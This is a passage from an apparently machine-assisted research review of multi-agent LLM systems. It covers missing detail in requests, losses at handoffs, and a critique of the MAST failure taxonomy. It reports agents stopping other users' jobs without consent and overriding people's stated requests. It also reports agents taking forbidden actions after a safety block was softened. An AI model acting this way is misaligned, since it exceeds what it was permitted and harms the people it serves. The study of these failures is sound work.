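| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 9.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 8.4 |

For three of the five models, the team did almost as well as the coordinator when each patient gave all the facts at once, but much worse when the facts were scattered. This is good evidence that scattered information can hurt a team more than a single agent, even when the agents can talk. The evidence only covers facts that somebody in the team already has, and lacking a fact that no patient or relative mentioned might harm the coordinator just as much.

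Scattering the facts made little difference to the gap for Opus 5 and Qwen. Opus 5's agents usually put the facts together. By the end of the morning, at least one agent knew everything relevant about 80% of the patients whom the team had failed to book in time. Many of those patients got an appointment on a later day because the agents would not move a routine visit. With Sonnet 5, at least one agent knew everything relevant about only 47% of the patients not booked in time, so missing information was a more plausible cause.

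Direct messages made Opus 5's team worse at the clinic, lowering its success rate across both versions from 81.0% of cases to 69.5%. Agents without direct messages could still see a shared calendar and leave notes on patients' records, which may have been a better way to pass on a fact than writing to dozens of colleagues.

### Which remedies worked where

The agents in the merge queue did better when they were told whose work had priority. In the hardest scenario, one change fixed a security flaw due for public announcement the next day, and another improved the formatting of some documentation. The testing machine had time for only three of the four changes. Each agent knew why its own user's change mattered but had to learn about the others through comments. Opus 5's team achieved 65% of the best value without the release manager's order of priority and 97% when every agent received it.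 The same information raised Sonnet 5's team only from 55% to 67%, but the team reached 95% when the instructions also told the agent with the lowest-priority change to stand down.

The users' interests conflicted just as much after the agents received this order, since somebody's change still had to wait, but the agents now had the rule they had lacked for deciding whose. The coordinator did not receive the order, but it could work out a sensible one because it had read all four users' messages. Its choice of which change to merge first matched the researchers' ranking in 97% to 100% of pairs of changes, compared with 19% to 49% for the teams. The tests of stated priorities are small, with at most five runs per scenario, and the instruction to stand down lowered Opus 5's score to 83%.

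A leader without guidance made the merge queue worse, lowering scores in the hardest scenario to 38% for Opus 5 and 44% for Sonnet 5. When the leader and the other agents knew the order and the leader began by dropping the last change, both models scored at least 95%.

With the shared computing budget, every kind of leader helped. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator, though teams serving 16 did not. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers told every leader to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, which is close to how they scored the results, but told the coordinator only "Do your best for everyone." The teams may have done better partly because their leader had a clearer specification.

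A high score in this environment does not mean that the users would be satisfied. Agents based on the GPT-5.6 models and Qwen stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. The score rewards the total value of the finished jobs, a standard the users never agreed to. How to weigh one person's work against another's is also part of the specification.

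Making agents read their messages helped with group bookings. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a budget of $92. Darius, who cannot eat gluten, has left a note asking the team to buy him two cheap side dishes so that the others can eat properly. This request conflicts with nobody's interests, but only his assistant has the note. Across all the scenarios, the agent that placed the order had either been sent the relevant request or belonged to the user who made it in 94% to 99% of completed runs. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of those runs, because agents often paid before a waiting message reached them.

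Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with software that refused payment until the agent had read its messages. The request then succeeded in 73.1% of Opus 5's runs and 62.3% of Sonnet 5's. Rerunning the same cases without this rule gave 45.5% and 30.3%, so the rule raised the success rate by roughly 30 percentage points. Putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference.

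Even when a request was in the agent's context, the final order honoured it in only 56% to 68% of runs. Adding house rules that told agents not to change another person's items without asking raised success from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, but in most runs agents still made changes that went against the request.

At the clinic, more detailed instructions worked best. They told agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on what relatives told them and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's team improved from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%, well above their coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. The experiment shows that a fuller specification can greatly improve a team's results, but because the coordinators did not receive these instructions, it does not show that a fuller specification helps a team more than it would help a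 single agent.

### When several agents do better

In a separate study, Anthropic built a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team whose agents had different roles, talked to each other and worked towards a common goal. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical.

Searching for security flaws suits a group of agents because one agent's mistake does not break another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions and a shared forum, and had them look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently in assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

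The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but around half of its finds were outside the areas where those agents had to look. Within those areas, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. Much of the group's advantage therefore seems to have come from being free to choose where to search. The instructions left that choice open, and agents could choose differently without harm because their findings did not have to fit together.

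## How a guess changes as it passes down a chain of agents

The agents in the previous experiments could reply to each other. In a chain, work moves mostly in one direction, and a later agent may see only what the agent before it wrote. By the end of the chain, an early guess can look like part of the user's request.

### From an incomplete request to an approved mistake

Suppose a shop owner gives three agents this request: "Total last month's sales for our accountant. Leave out refunded orders." The accountant needs the total without sales tax, but the request doesn't mention tax. A planner tells a worker: "Add up all orders from the last 30 days, including sales tax."

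The planner has left out the refund rule, changed the period and guessed about the tax. The worker hasn't seen the owner's message, so it cannot tell which parts of the instruction came from the owner. The guess about tax may even look like the most certain part because it is so specific.

The worker then finds that some customers paid in euros. Its instruction doesn't mention currencies, so it converts these orders at today's exchange rate and reports one total. The checker receives the planner's instruction and the worker's report. It adds up the orders again, gets the same total, confirms that the total includes tax, and approves the report.

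*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the work independently. But even a checker without this bias would approve the sales report if its only standard is the planner's instruction.

Four processes are at work in this example, and each leaves different evidence in a trace.

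| Process | In the example | What a trace would show |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The planner leaves out the rule about refunds | The rule is in the planner's input but not in its message to the worker |
| Distortion | "Last month" becomes "the last 30 days" | Both messages cover the point, but with different meanings |
| Hardening | The planner's guess about tax becomes an instruction | Nothing the planner received supports the instruction, and its reasoning may call it an assumption |
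| Addition | The worker chooses an exchange rate | The choice first appears in the worker's reasoning, code or tool calls |

An instruction that goes beyond the user's message is not always a guess, since the planner may have found the shop's accounting rules in a file. Anyone reading the trace has to check the files and tool results each agent saw, as well as the messages. This checker could have questioned the exchange rate, which the planner's instruction didn't mention, but it couldn't have found the other three faults from the input it was given.

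### Details that never reach the next agent

Cemri and colleagues recorded a case of omission, a run in which a phone agent never told its supervisor the required username format. Each failed login gave the supervisor a reason to ask about the username, but didn't show what was wrong with it.

In that run the detail never reached a supervisor. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, describes a case where an orchestrator left a detail out of its instructions to a subagent. The orchestrator, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to produce a program that reviews contracts for compliance. It delegated the coding to a subagent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote in each call, plus any files in the workspace. The contract would arrive in a field called `file_data`, but the orchestrator's message said only that the input could include a list of files. The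 subagent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` or `b64`, so the finished program never read the contract.

Here the omission led to an addition, because the subagent filled the gap with guesses. It tried three names, which suggests that it had noticed the gap. A single agent would have had a better chance, since the same agent would have read the file that defines the fields and written the code.

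*AppSci-Bench* sorts such failures into handoff losses, elicitation gaps and implementation errors, which correspond closely to lost, absent and disobeyed details.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Wang that compares one agent with several on tasks about financial rules. The rate at which facts about policy were weakened or lost rose from 0% with one agent in a single loop to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. The 0% is unsurprising because a single agent has no handoff at which to lose a fact. The 85% comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may pass on more of the facts intact.

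### Requirements that lose their force

A detail can also survive every handoff and still stop affecting what the agents do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and one agent notices that nobody has approved the summary. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

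Sun and colleagues tested this with 1,296 runs in which a reviewing agent had correctly identified a condition that blocked an action. A model then wrote a handoff to another agent, which chose what to do without seeing the full policy. In one comparison, they varied how much the handoff compressed the reviewer's finding, with 48 runs for each version.

| Handoff | Block weakened or lost | Agent chose the forbidden action |
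|---|---|---|
| Finding copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Heavier compression (two versions) | 100% | 83.3% and 79.2% |

The light summaries show why a good result is weak evidence of a good handoff. A quarter of them weakened the block, but no agent took the forbidden action. Another agent might have taken it if given the same summary with different instructions.

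When the researchers restored none of the information missing from the finding, agents chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restoring the missing prerequisite, such as the security approval, reduced this only to 73.4%, while restoring a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to 0%. Most agents could apparently work with an incomplete account of the problem as long as they knew it was a reason to stop.

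These percentages overstate how often agents would ignore a requirement in ordinary use. The agents were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats alone block an action, so when a handoff turned a block into a caveat, those instructions allowed the forbidden action. The table also doesn't show the effect of adding more agents, because the versions differed in wording and format as well as in the number of steps, and in the multi-step versions a model wrote all the steps in one response.

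### Guesses that gain force

When an agent drops "I assume" from a handoff, the guess looks firmer to the next agent, just as a requirement looks weaker without "must". The planner in the sales example could easily have written "including sales tax (my assumption)", which would have given the worker or the checker a reason to ask.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports this kind of loss in claims that somebody has authorized an action. Handoffs often kept the claim but weakened or removed the note that nobody had verified it, and models reviewing actions for safety then approved risky ones much more often. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with answers to factual questions. An agent may be unsure which founder of a company a question refers to, or how two dates compare, and still write a fluent answer that shows no doubt. A checker that receives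 only the answer then has no reason to ask for clarification.

Both works concern facts that an agent has not verified. A guess about what the user wants is harder to catch, because a later agent can look up a date but usually not whether the accountant wanted tax included. Agents probably drop the words that mark a guess in the same way in both cases, but neither work measures how often a planner's guess about a missing detail turns into an instruction.

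### Texts that models rewrite many times

Relay experiments isolate distortion by having models rewrite a text repeatedly. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. One original news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after the lorry's load fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version after 10 rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead. In the version after 50 rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation.

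Translating through French, German and Dutch preserved meaning better than translating through Thai. The most demanding chains mixed several languages and models, with three or five translations per round. After 10 rounds, the original text supported only 5% to 8% of the statements in the new text. After 100 rounds, it supported 4%, so nearly all the loss occurred in the first 10.

Distortion does not have to keep growing. At a temperature close to zero, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stabilized. Instructions that prohibited additions, omissions and changes also preserved more of the original.

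The accuracy score does not detect missing detail. It checks whether the original supports each statement in the new text, so a translation that left out half the article could still score perfectly. Mohamed and colleagues also measured word overlap, but this falls even when a model only rephrases the same point. Their results are therefore better evidence about distortion than about omission. They also come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, and few agent systems pass a text along 100 times.

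In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied what such texts eventually become. They tested six models in chains of 50 steps and gave each chain one of three tasks: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rudeness or disrespect).

They then fitted a straight line to each property:

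final value = I + s × initial value

If s is close to 1, the texts differ about as much at the end of the chain as at the start. If s is close to 0, they end up nearly the same, whatever they were like at first. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the *attractor*, the value towards which a chain pulls its texts, and calculate the attractor's position as I / (1 − s).

As a made-up example, suppose I is 400 characters and s is 0.2. A 500-character text stays at 500, which is the attractor, while a 1,000-character text shrinks to 600. The difference between them falls from 500 characters to 100.

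The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Perez and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another experiment that varied only how much freedom the instructions allowed. With more freedom, the final text depended more on the model's habits and less on the text it had received.

This relay result is the most relevant to underspecified tasks because it suggests that, when instructions are loose, a chain of agents may gradually replace the particulars of a user's request with whatever the model usually produces. But the experiment measured general properties of texts, not whether the agents completed a task correctly, and it did not involve removing a detail that a user needed.

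The direction of change also varied between models. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o mini. The result of a single step did not reliably predict the result of the whole chain. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who tests only one handoff could therefore choose the wrong model for a long chain.

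### How far an early error travels

Other experiments plant a fault at the start of a chain and count how many later stages it affects. *OrchestraBench* (2026) did this with Claude models on chains of three to seven stages that involved calculations, planting one of five faults in each chain. The fault closest to missing detail is an ambiguous instruction. The table shows how many later stages the ambiguous instruction corrupted on average, over about 30 runs for each chain length. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

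| Stages in the chain | Later stages at risk | Stages corrupted | Share of those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 7 | 5 | 3.7 | 74% |

Longer chains had more corrupted stages, but the share of stages that were corrupted stayed roughly constant. If every stage had a separate 30% chance of correcting the fault for good, the longest chain would average about 1.9 corrupted stages (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵). The actual average was 3.7. The results better fit a simpler pattern, in which the agents either interpreted the instruction correctly at the first opportunity or passed on a wrong reading that no later agent corrected. The samples are small, but this pattern is what one would expect if agents can't tell that a guess is a guess after the first handoff.

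Three other faults, including irrelevant information in the context and conflicting outputs, corrupted every later stage that was at risk. This is partly due to the design, since a wrong number in a chain of calculations makes every result that depends on it wrong. Failed tool calls corrupted no later stages, because the agents noticed the failure and did the calculation themselves.

Most studies that plant errors in multi-agent systems use false statements rather than missing details. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) inserts factual errors into the early outputs of agent chains, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compares errors that start with the first agent, a central coordinator or an ordinary worker. These designs can show how a wrong fact spreads, but they reveal less about how a guess at a missing detail does. A later agent may know or be able to find something that contradicts a false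 date, but nothing in the chain contradicts an earlier agent's decision to include sales tax when the instructions don't mention it.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) also plants errors, in questions that require several facts. It compares putting an error in the input that all the agents share with putting it in the input of only one, which is relevant to how an orchestrator briefs its subagents. Accuracy was lower with the shared error in every combination of model and workflow that the researchers tested. A likely reason is that when only one agent has the error, the others still have the correct version and can contradict it.

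The same could happen when an orchestrator copies its guess into every brief. The subagents' work will then fit together even if the guess is wrong, so there will be no conflict between the parts to reveal the mistake.

### What later agents can catch

The data processing inequality limits what an agent can recover from a message alone, so a later agent has the best chance of catching an early guess when it has information that did not pass through the agent that made the guess. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents judged a series of cases in turn, each partly relying on the conclusion of the agent before it. Some agents also saw a set of social media comments that leaned to one side. When only the first agent saw the comments, the shift in opinion shrank by 54% over two handoffs. More of the shift remained when every agent saw them. This result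 may not carry over to choices such as whether to include tax, which are either right or wrong and cannot move back by degrees as opinions can.

In the group debates analyzed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, letting agents retrieve documents also reduced the failure rate on two sets of factual questions, from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

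Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones. The biggest difference was that a wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. This difference is partly true by definition, because a group that never corrects its reading of the question will usually get the wrong answer, but it still shows that an early mistake need not decide the outcome.

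Agents often fail to use the evidence that would correct them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original error and found a median of five recorded steps between that error and its first visible symptom. Usually, one agent sent a mistaken belief to another, which then acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the run contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. In CaptainAgent, another multi-agent system, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents used such evidence and recovered.

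A final check can miss a broken requirement if the text it checks against is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested a system in which only the orchestrator reads the user's request. It extracts a list of requirements, and after the other agents decide, either a program or a language model checks their decision against the list. With Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, and the language model caught 59.0%. When given a correct list, the program caught all of them, so the decisions it had missed were due to mistakes in the orchestrator's list. Some of these tests involved deliberate tampering, so the percentages do not estimate how often requirements get lost by accident. But the result confirms the problem in the sales example, where the checker also relied on another agent's account of what the user wanted.

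Chen and colleagues also cite MasDrift, a study which found that agents took fewer unauthorized actions when each call referred back to the original request. Similarly, a checker that had the shop owner's message would see that the rule about refunds was missing and that "last month" had become "the last 30 days". The owner never mentioned tax, so a careful checker could see that the instruction to include it had no source, but only the owner or the accountant could say whether it was right.

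## The Berkeley study of failed runs and the share it gives to specification

Most of the experiments so far show what happens after researchers remove a detail or plant an error. Recorded runs can show which faults arise without such interference. Cemri and colleagues, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, assembled the best-known collection of these runs. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is the source of the often-repeated figure that 79% of multi-agent failures come from specification and coordination.

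That figure is much weaker evidence about missing detail than it seems. It combines two categories, and most of the faults in them can occur even when the specification is complete. Only one of MAST's 14 failure modes is defined as involving unclear or incomplete information, and it accounts for 6.8% of the recorded faults.

### How the researchers built MAST

Six experts read about 150 traces. They used *grounded theory*, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. They noted what went wrong in each run, grouped similar faults and revised the groups as they read more.

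They then tested whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. In each of three rounds, annotators separately labelled the same five traces and compared their labels. Between rounds, they discussed their disagreements and changed the definitions. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

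Here pₒ is the share of judgments on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because most faults are absent from most traces. If two annotators each mark a fault as present in 10% of traces, they will agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²) even if they choose the traces at random. If they agree 95% of the time, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

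Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was poor in the first round, at 0.24, then rose to 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two. The abstract by Cemri and colleagues reports 0.88, the average of the last two rounds. People who had discussed the definitions at length could clearly apply them consistently, but the test used only 15 traces, and outsiders might agree less. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, for example if both conclude that an agent disobeyed an instruction that never reached it.

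Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to label them. On traces that experts had already labelled, o1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77 and had a *recall* of 0.77, meaning it found 77% of the faults they had marked. It then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One, OpenManus and AG2. The published percentages are based on o1's labels rather than the experts'.

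o1 missed 23% of the faults, and it may have missed some kinds more often than others, which would distort their shares of the total. A repeated step is plain to see in a trace, but to spot an unasked question, the annotator has to realize that the agent should have asked it. In an invented example, 100 traces contain repeated steps and another 100 contain a failure to ask. If o1 finds 95 of the former and 59 of the latter, its overall recall is 77%, but repetition appears to make up 62% of the faults when its true share is half.

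### The 14 failure modes

The table gives the modes and shares from the third version of the study.

| Category | Failure mode | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | Breaking a stated constraint or requirement | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role | Stepping outside the agent's assigned responsibilities | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating steps | Needlessly redoing finished work | 15.7% |
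| System design | Losing history | Dropping recent parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | Failing to recognize the conditions for ending the work | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation | Restarting a discussion without good reason | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | Going ahead with unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
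| Inter-agent misalignment | Derailing | Drifting away from the task's objective | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholding information | Not sharing something that another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent | Disregarding its input or advice | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Mismatch of reasoning and action | Doing something other than what the agent's reasoning called for | 13.2% |
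| Task verification | Stopping too early | Ending before the agents have met the objectives | 6.2% |
| Task verification | Incomplete verification | Skipping all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | Checking the work badly | 9.1% |

The categories group failures by stage of the run more than by cause. Faults that could have started in the system's setup go under system design, faults in the agents' work on the task go under misalignment, and faults in finishing or checking go under verification. This is a reasonable way to organize a long trace, but a detail missing from the specification can produce a symptom at any stage. For example, an agent with a vague goal may drift from what the user wanted, and a checker without clear criteria may approve bad work.

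### Where the 79% comes from

The shares and the name of the category that includes specification have changed with each revision of the study. Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* reports the percentages from the first version, which called the taxonomy MASFT.

| Category | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or system design | 37% | 41.77% | 44.2% |
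| Inter-agent misalignment | 31% | 36.94% | 32.35% |
| Task verification | 31% | 21.30% | 23.5% |
| Top two rows combined | 68% | 78.71% | 76.55% |

The first category was originally called "specification and system design", then "specification issues", and is now called "system design issues". The 79% figure is the sum of 41.77% and 36.94% from the second version, and the same sum from the third version is about 77%.

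The change of name matters more than the two-point change in the share, which is minor. The name "specification issues" suggests that poor instructions cause 41.77% of failures, but the category in that version already covered repetition, lost history and disobedience. The newer name describes this mixture better.

Many writers combine the versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the second version's shares. Shah (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a guide from a company that sells specification software, attributes those shares to the third version's 1,600 traces. Hayes (2026), in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, takes the total from the second version and the shares of individual failure modes from the third. His 79% also counts every case of inter-agent misalignment as a specification problem, including mismatches between an agent's reasoning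 and its actions.

### How much of this is missing detail?

Disobeying the task and disobeying a role together make up 13.3% of the labels. In both modes, the agent breaks a requirement it was given, so neither is underspecification in the sense of a missing detail. A developer who responded by adding requirements might even cause more of these failures, since the agent would have more to disobey.

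Some failures with these labels may come from a detail lost between agents, because a lost rule and an ignored one can leave the same fault in the finished work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a newer classification of failures between agents with separate contexts, includes a delegation fault called "scope distortion" and gives disobeying the task as its nearest equivalent in MAST. ChatDev's fixed word list for Wordle, described earlier, could also have come from either a lost rule or an ignored one.

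Repeated steps are the most common fault, at 15.7%. Hayes attributes them to stopping conditions that are ambiguous or missing from the specification, but the definition doesn't require this, and MAST has a separate mode for agents that fail to recognize when to stop. An agent can also repeat a step because it has lost track of what it did or keeps trying a command that fails, and a longer specification would not obviously help with either.

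Losing history (2.8%) is a failure to keep information the agent once had. If the lost information includes an instruction, this failure is also a lost detail.

Not knowing when to stop (12.4%) is the hardest mode in this category to classify. The developer may never have said what counts as finished, or may have said so clearly to an agent that failed to notice. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a maths problem with missing data, where the original gap was in the task itself. The right response is to ask for the data or report that the problem can't be solved without them, so the run would serve equally well as an example of failing to ask for clarification.

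Failing to ask (6.8%) is the only mode whose definition mentions unclear or incomplete data, but it is in the misalignment category. The system design share therefore omits the mode most relevant to estimating the effect of missing detail. Failing to ask also includes cases where one agent had the information another needed. In the failed logins described earlier, the supervisor should have asked about the username, and another agent already knew the required format.

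The share that belongs to "specification" therefore depends on what the word includes:

| What counts as a specification failure | Modes included | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead with unclear or incomplete data | Failing to ask | 6.8% |
| The same, plus unclear stopping conditions | Add not knowing when to stop | 19.2% |
| The same, plus information lost along the way | Add withholding information and losing history | 22.9% |
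| The same, plus disobedience | Add disobeying the task or role | 36.2% |
| Everything under system design | All five modes in that category | 44.2% |
| Everything under system design, plus failing to ask | Those five modes and failing to ask | 51.0% |

The most defensible estimate of how often agents lacked a detail they needed is 7% to 19%. The top of that range is generous, because it rests on the assumption that every agent that failed to stop had unclear stopping conditions.

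These figures depend on how the labels are interpreted. The true share could be below 7% if another agent often had the missing information, or above 19% if many agents strayed from the task or approved bad work because nobody had told them what the user wanted. The MAST labels don't show which is the case, because no failure mode covers whether the necessary detail was present in the original request and in each later message.

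### What a share of labels measures

The 14 percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, so each is a share of all the labels, not of the failed runs. The two shares may differ greatly because one trace can have several labels. Suppose ten runs fail, and in each one an agent disobeys the task and four other faults occur. Disobedience then accounts for only 20% of the labels, even though it occurs in every failed run.

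The shares also don't measure how many failed runs would succeed if a developer fixed a given fault. A run with three faults may still fail after the developer fixes one, and some faults do no harm.

Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs. With MetaGPT, they applied the label for disobeying the task to 33.3% of the successes and 16.7% of the failures. If the label marked a cause of failure, it should be more common among the failures.

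However, the groups are very small. All the published percentages for MetaGPT fit 12 successful runs and 18 failed ones, so the mode probably appeared in 4 of 12 successes and 3 of 18 failures. Removing the label from one success and adding it to one failure would change the rates to 25% and 22%. With these counts, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.39. If disobedience were unrelated to success, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

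The comparison shows that MAST's labels can appear in successful runs. One likely reason is that the test of success did not check the requirement that the agent broke. However, the comparison is not evidence that disobedience helps. The ChatDev figures are consistent with similarly small groups of 10 successes and 20 failures, so they are not enough to show which modes distinguish a failed run from a successful one either.

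The overall shares also depend on which runs the researchers collected. AG2 conversations about maths problems account for 597 of the 1,642 traces, or 36%. The rates of the three categories vary by benchmark, so the same systems would have produced different shares in a collection with fewer maths problems and more programming.

For the same reason, a fault's share can rise without the fault becoming more common. Suppose newer models stopped repeating steps and nothing else changed. The share for failing to ask for clarification would rise from 6.8% to 8.1%, and the share for system design would fall from 44.2% to 33.8%, even though agents asked for clarification as often as before and followed their specifications no better. This is a practical concern because the models in the study, which include GPT-4o, models from the Claude 3 family, Qwen 2.5 and CodeLlama, date from 2023 to 2025, and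 developers have since released far more capable ones.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that losing history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps depend on this shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes account for 20.7% of the labels. The argument seems too strong for repetition, since an agent can redo its own work whatever the others can see. But the mix of faults would probably differ among agents that work for separate people and keep their information private, as some of the agents in the previous experiments did.

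### Design or model?

MAST has no category for the limits of the underlying model. An annotator who sees an agent break a clear rule has to label it as disobedience, which counts under system design, even if the model was too weak to follow the rule. Because annotators had no way to record model failures, their absence from the results is not evidence that none occurred.

The choice of model can greatly affect how often a failure mode appears. The researchers ran MetaGPT with different models and counted the runs that showed each mode. Disobeying the task appeared in 12 of 100 runs with Qwen and in 94 of 100 with CodeLlama, a coding model that Meta released in 2023. MetaGPT was the same in both cases, so its design alone cannot explain the difference.

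Cemri and colleagues accept that weak models can produce such faults, but argue that the model is not the whole explanation, because a better design can improve results with the same model. They support this with changes to ChatDev and AG2, which a later section examines. They also draw on research showing that human organizations can fail badly because of a flawed structure, even when their members are capable. They therefore conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST, and that developers also need to understand how to organize agents.

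The analogy makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't establish how large the effect of design is. Experiments from the previous sections suggest that both design and the choice of model matter. At the simulated clinic, more detailed instructions greatly improved the teams' results without any change of model. In Anthropic's test with scattered facts, Mythos 5 groups did far better than groups of other models under the same arrangement.

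Cemri and colleagues doubt that better message formats will be enough to fix misalignment, because agents need to infer what other agents know and need to be told. Developers may be able to compensate with better handoffs, but the researchers suggest training models for this kind of social reasoning as well.

Often it makes no sense to attribute a failure to the design alone or the model alone. Suppose an agent overlooks a rule on the twelfth page of its instructions. A stronger model might have noticed it, and the same model might have noticed it in a one-page brief. An analyst could therefore attribute the whole failure to either the design or the model. Dividing 100% of failures between them would require a rule for such cases, and MAST does not have one.

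### How others have restated the figures

Later accounts often present these results as a record of systems in commercial use. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) write that multi-agent systems fail in production between 41% and 87% of the time. Hayes refers to more than 1,600 "production failure traces" and lists CrewAI, LangGraph and OpenAI Swarm among the systems studied, but the study included none of the three.

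The failure rates come from benchmark tests. They are the lowest and highest results among systems tested on different tasks, so the range does not show how reliable any one system is or how it performs for paying customers. Companies' failure rates could be lower, because they often choose narrower tasks than a benchmark does and have people check the results, or higher, because their tasks may be less clearly specified.

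Some writers have added claims about how quickly deployed systems fail. The study could not have supplied these, because the researchers collected separate runs of set tasks and did not follow any system after its release. The blogger Tian Pan (2025), in *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, claims that most systems in production fail within weeks, although he correctly describes the failure rates as benchmark results in the next sentence. Shah claims that most fail within hours of deployment.

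Treating the 79% as proof that models are not to blame is a more consequential mistake. *ToMAS* (2026) attributes most of the failures to defects in specification and coordination "rather than base-model weaknesses", and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make the same contrast. Tian Pan also rules out model capability as a cause, and warns that a system may keep failing in exactly the same way after its developer switches to a better model. That can happen, but the comparison of Qwen and CodeLlama shows that it doesn't always.

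Hayes also describes the remaining 21% as infrastructure or model problems, but in the study it consists of task verification failures: stopping too early, skipping checks and checking badly. He criticizes companies for working on this smaller part and neglecting specification. The study's categories do not support this criticism, because they do not separate faults that a fuller specification would prevent from faults that software could block during a run.

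The shares listed in a later paper may also repeat MAST's data rather than independently confirm it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify failures in other agents and presents the shares as the prevalence in its own trajectories. But they match the third version of MAST for many failure modes, including 11.8% for disobeying the task, 15.7% for repeating steps and 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification. Two separate collections of runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so this list should not count as a second measurement.

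Some accounts are more careful. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives the shares as approximately 42% and 37% "in one reported breakdown". *Maat* (2026), which proposes software for checking handoffs, matches its checks to MAST's modes but leaves out how common each mode is, because the percentages changed between revisions. This is sensible because the definitions can help a developer find faults even if the shares differ in another system. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to agents that handle IT problems.

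### What a single agent would have done

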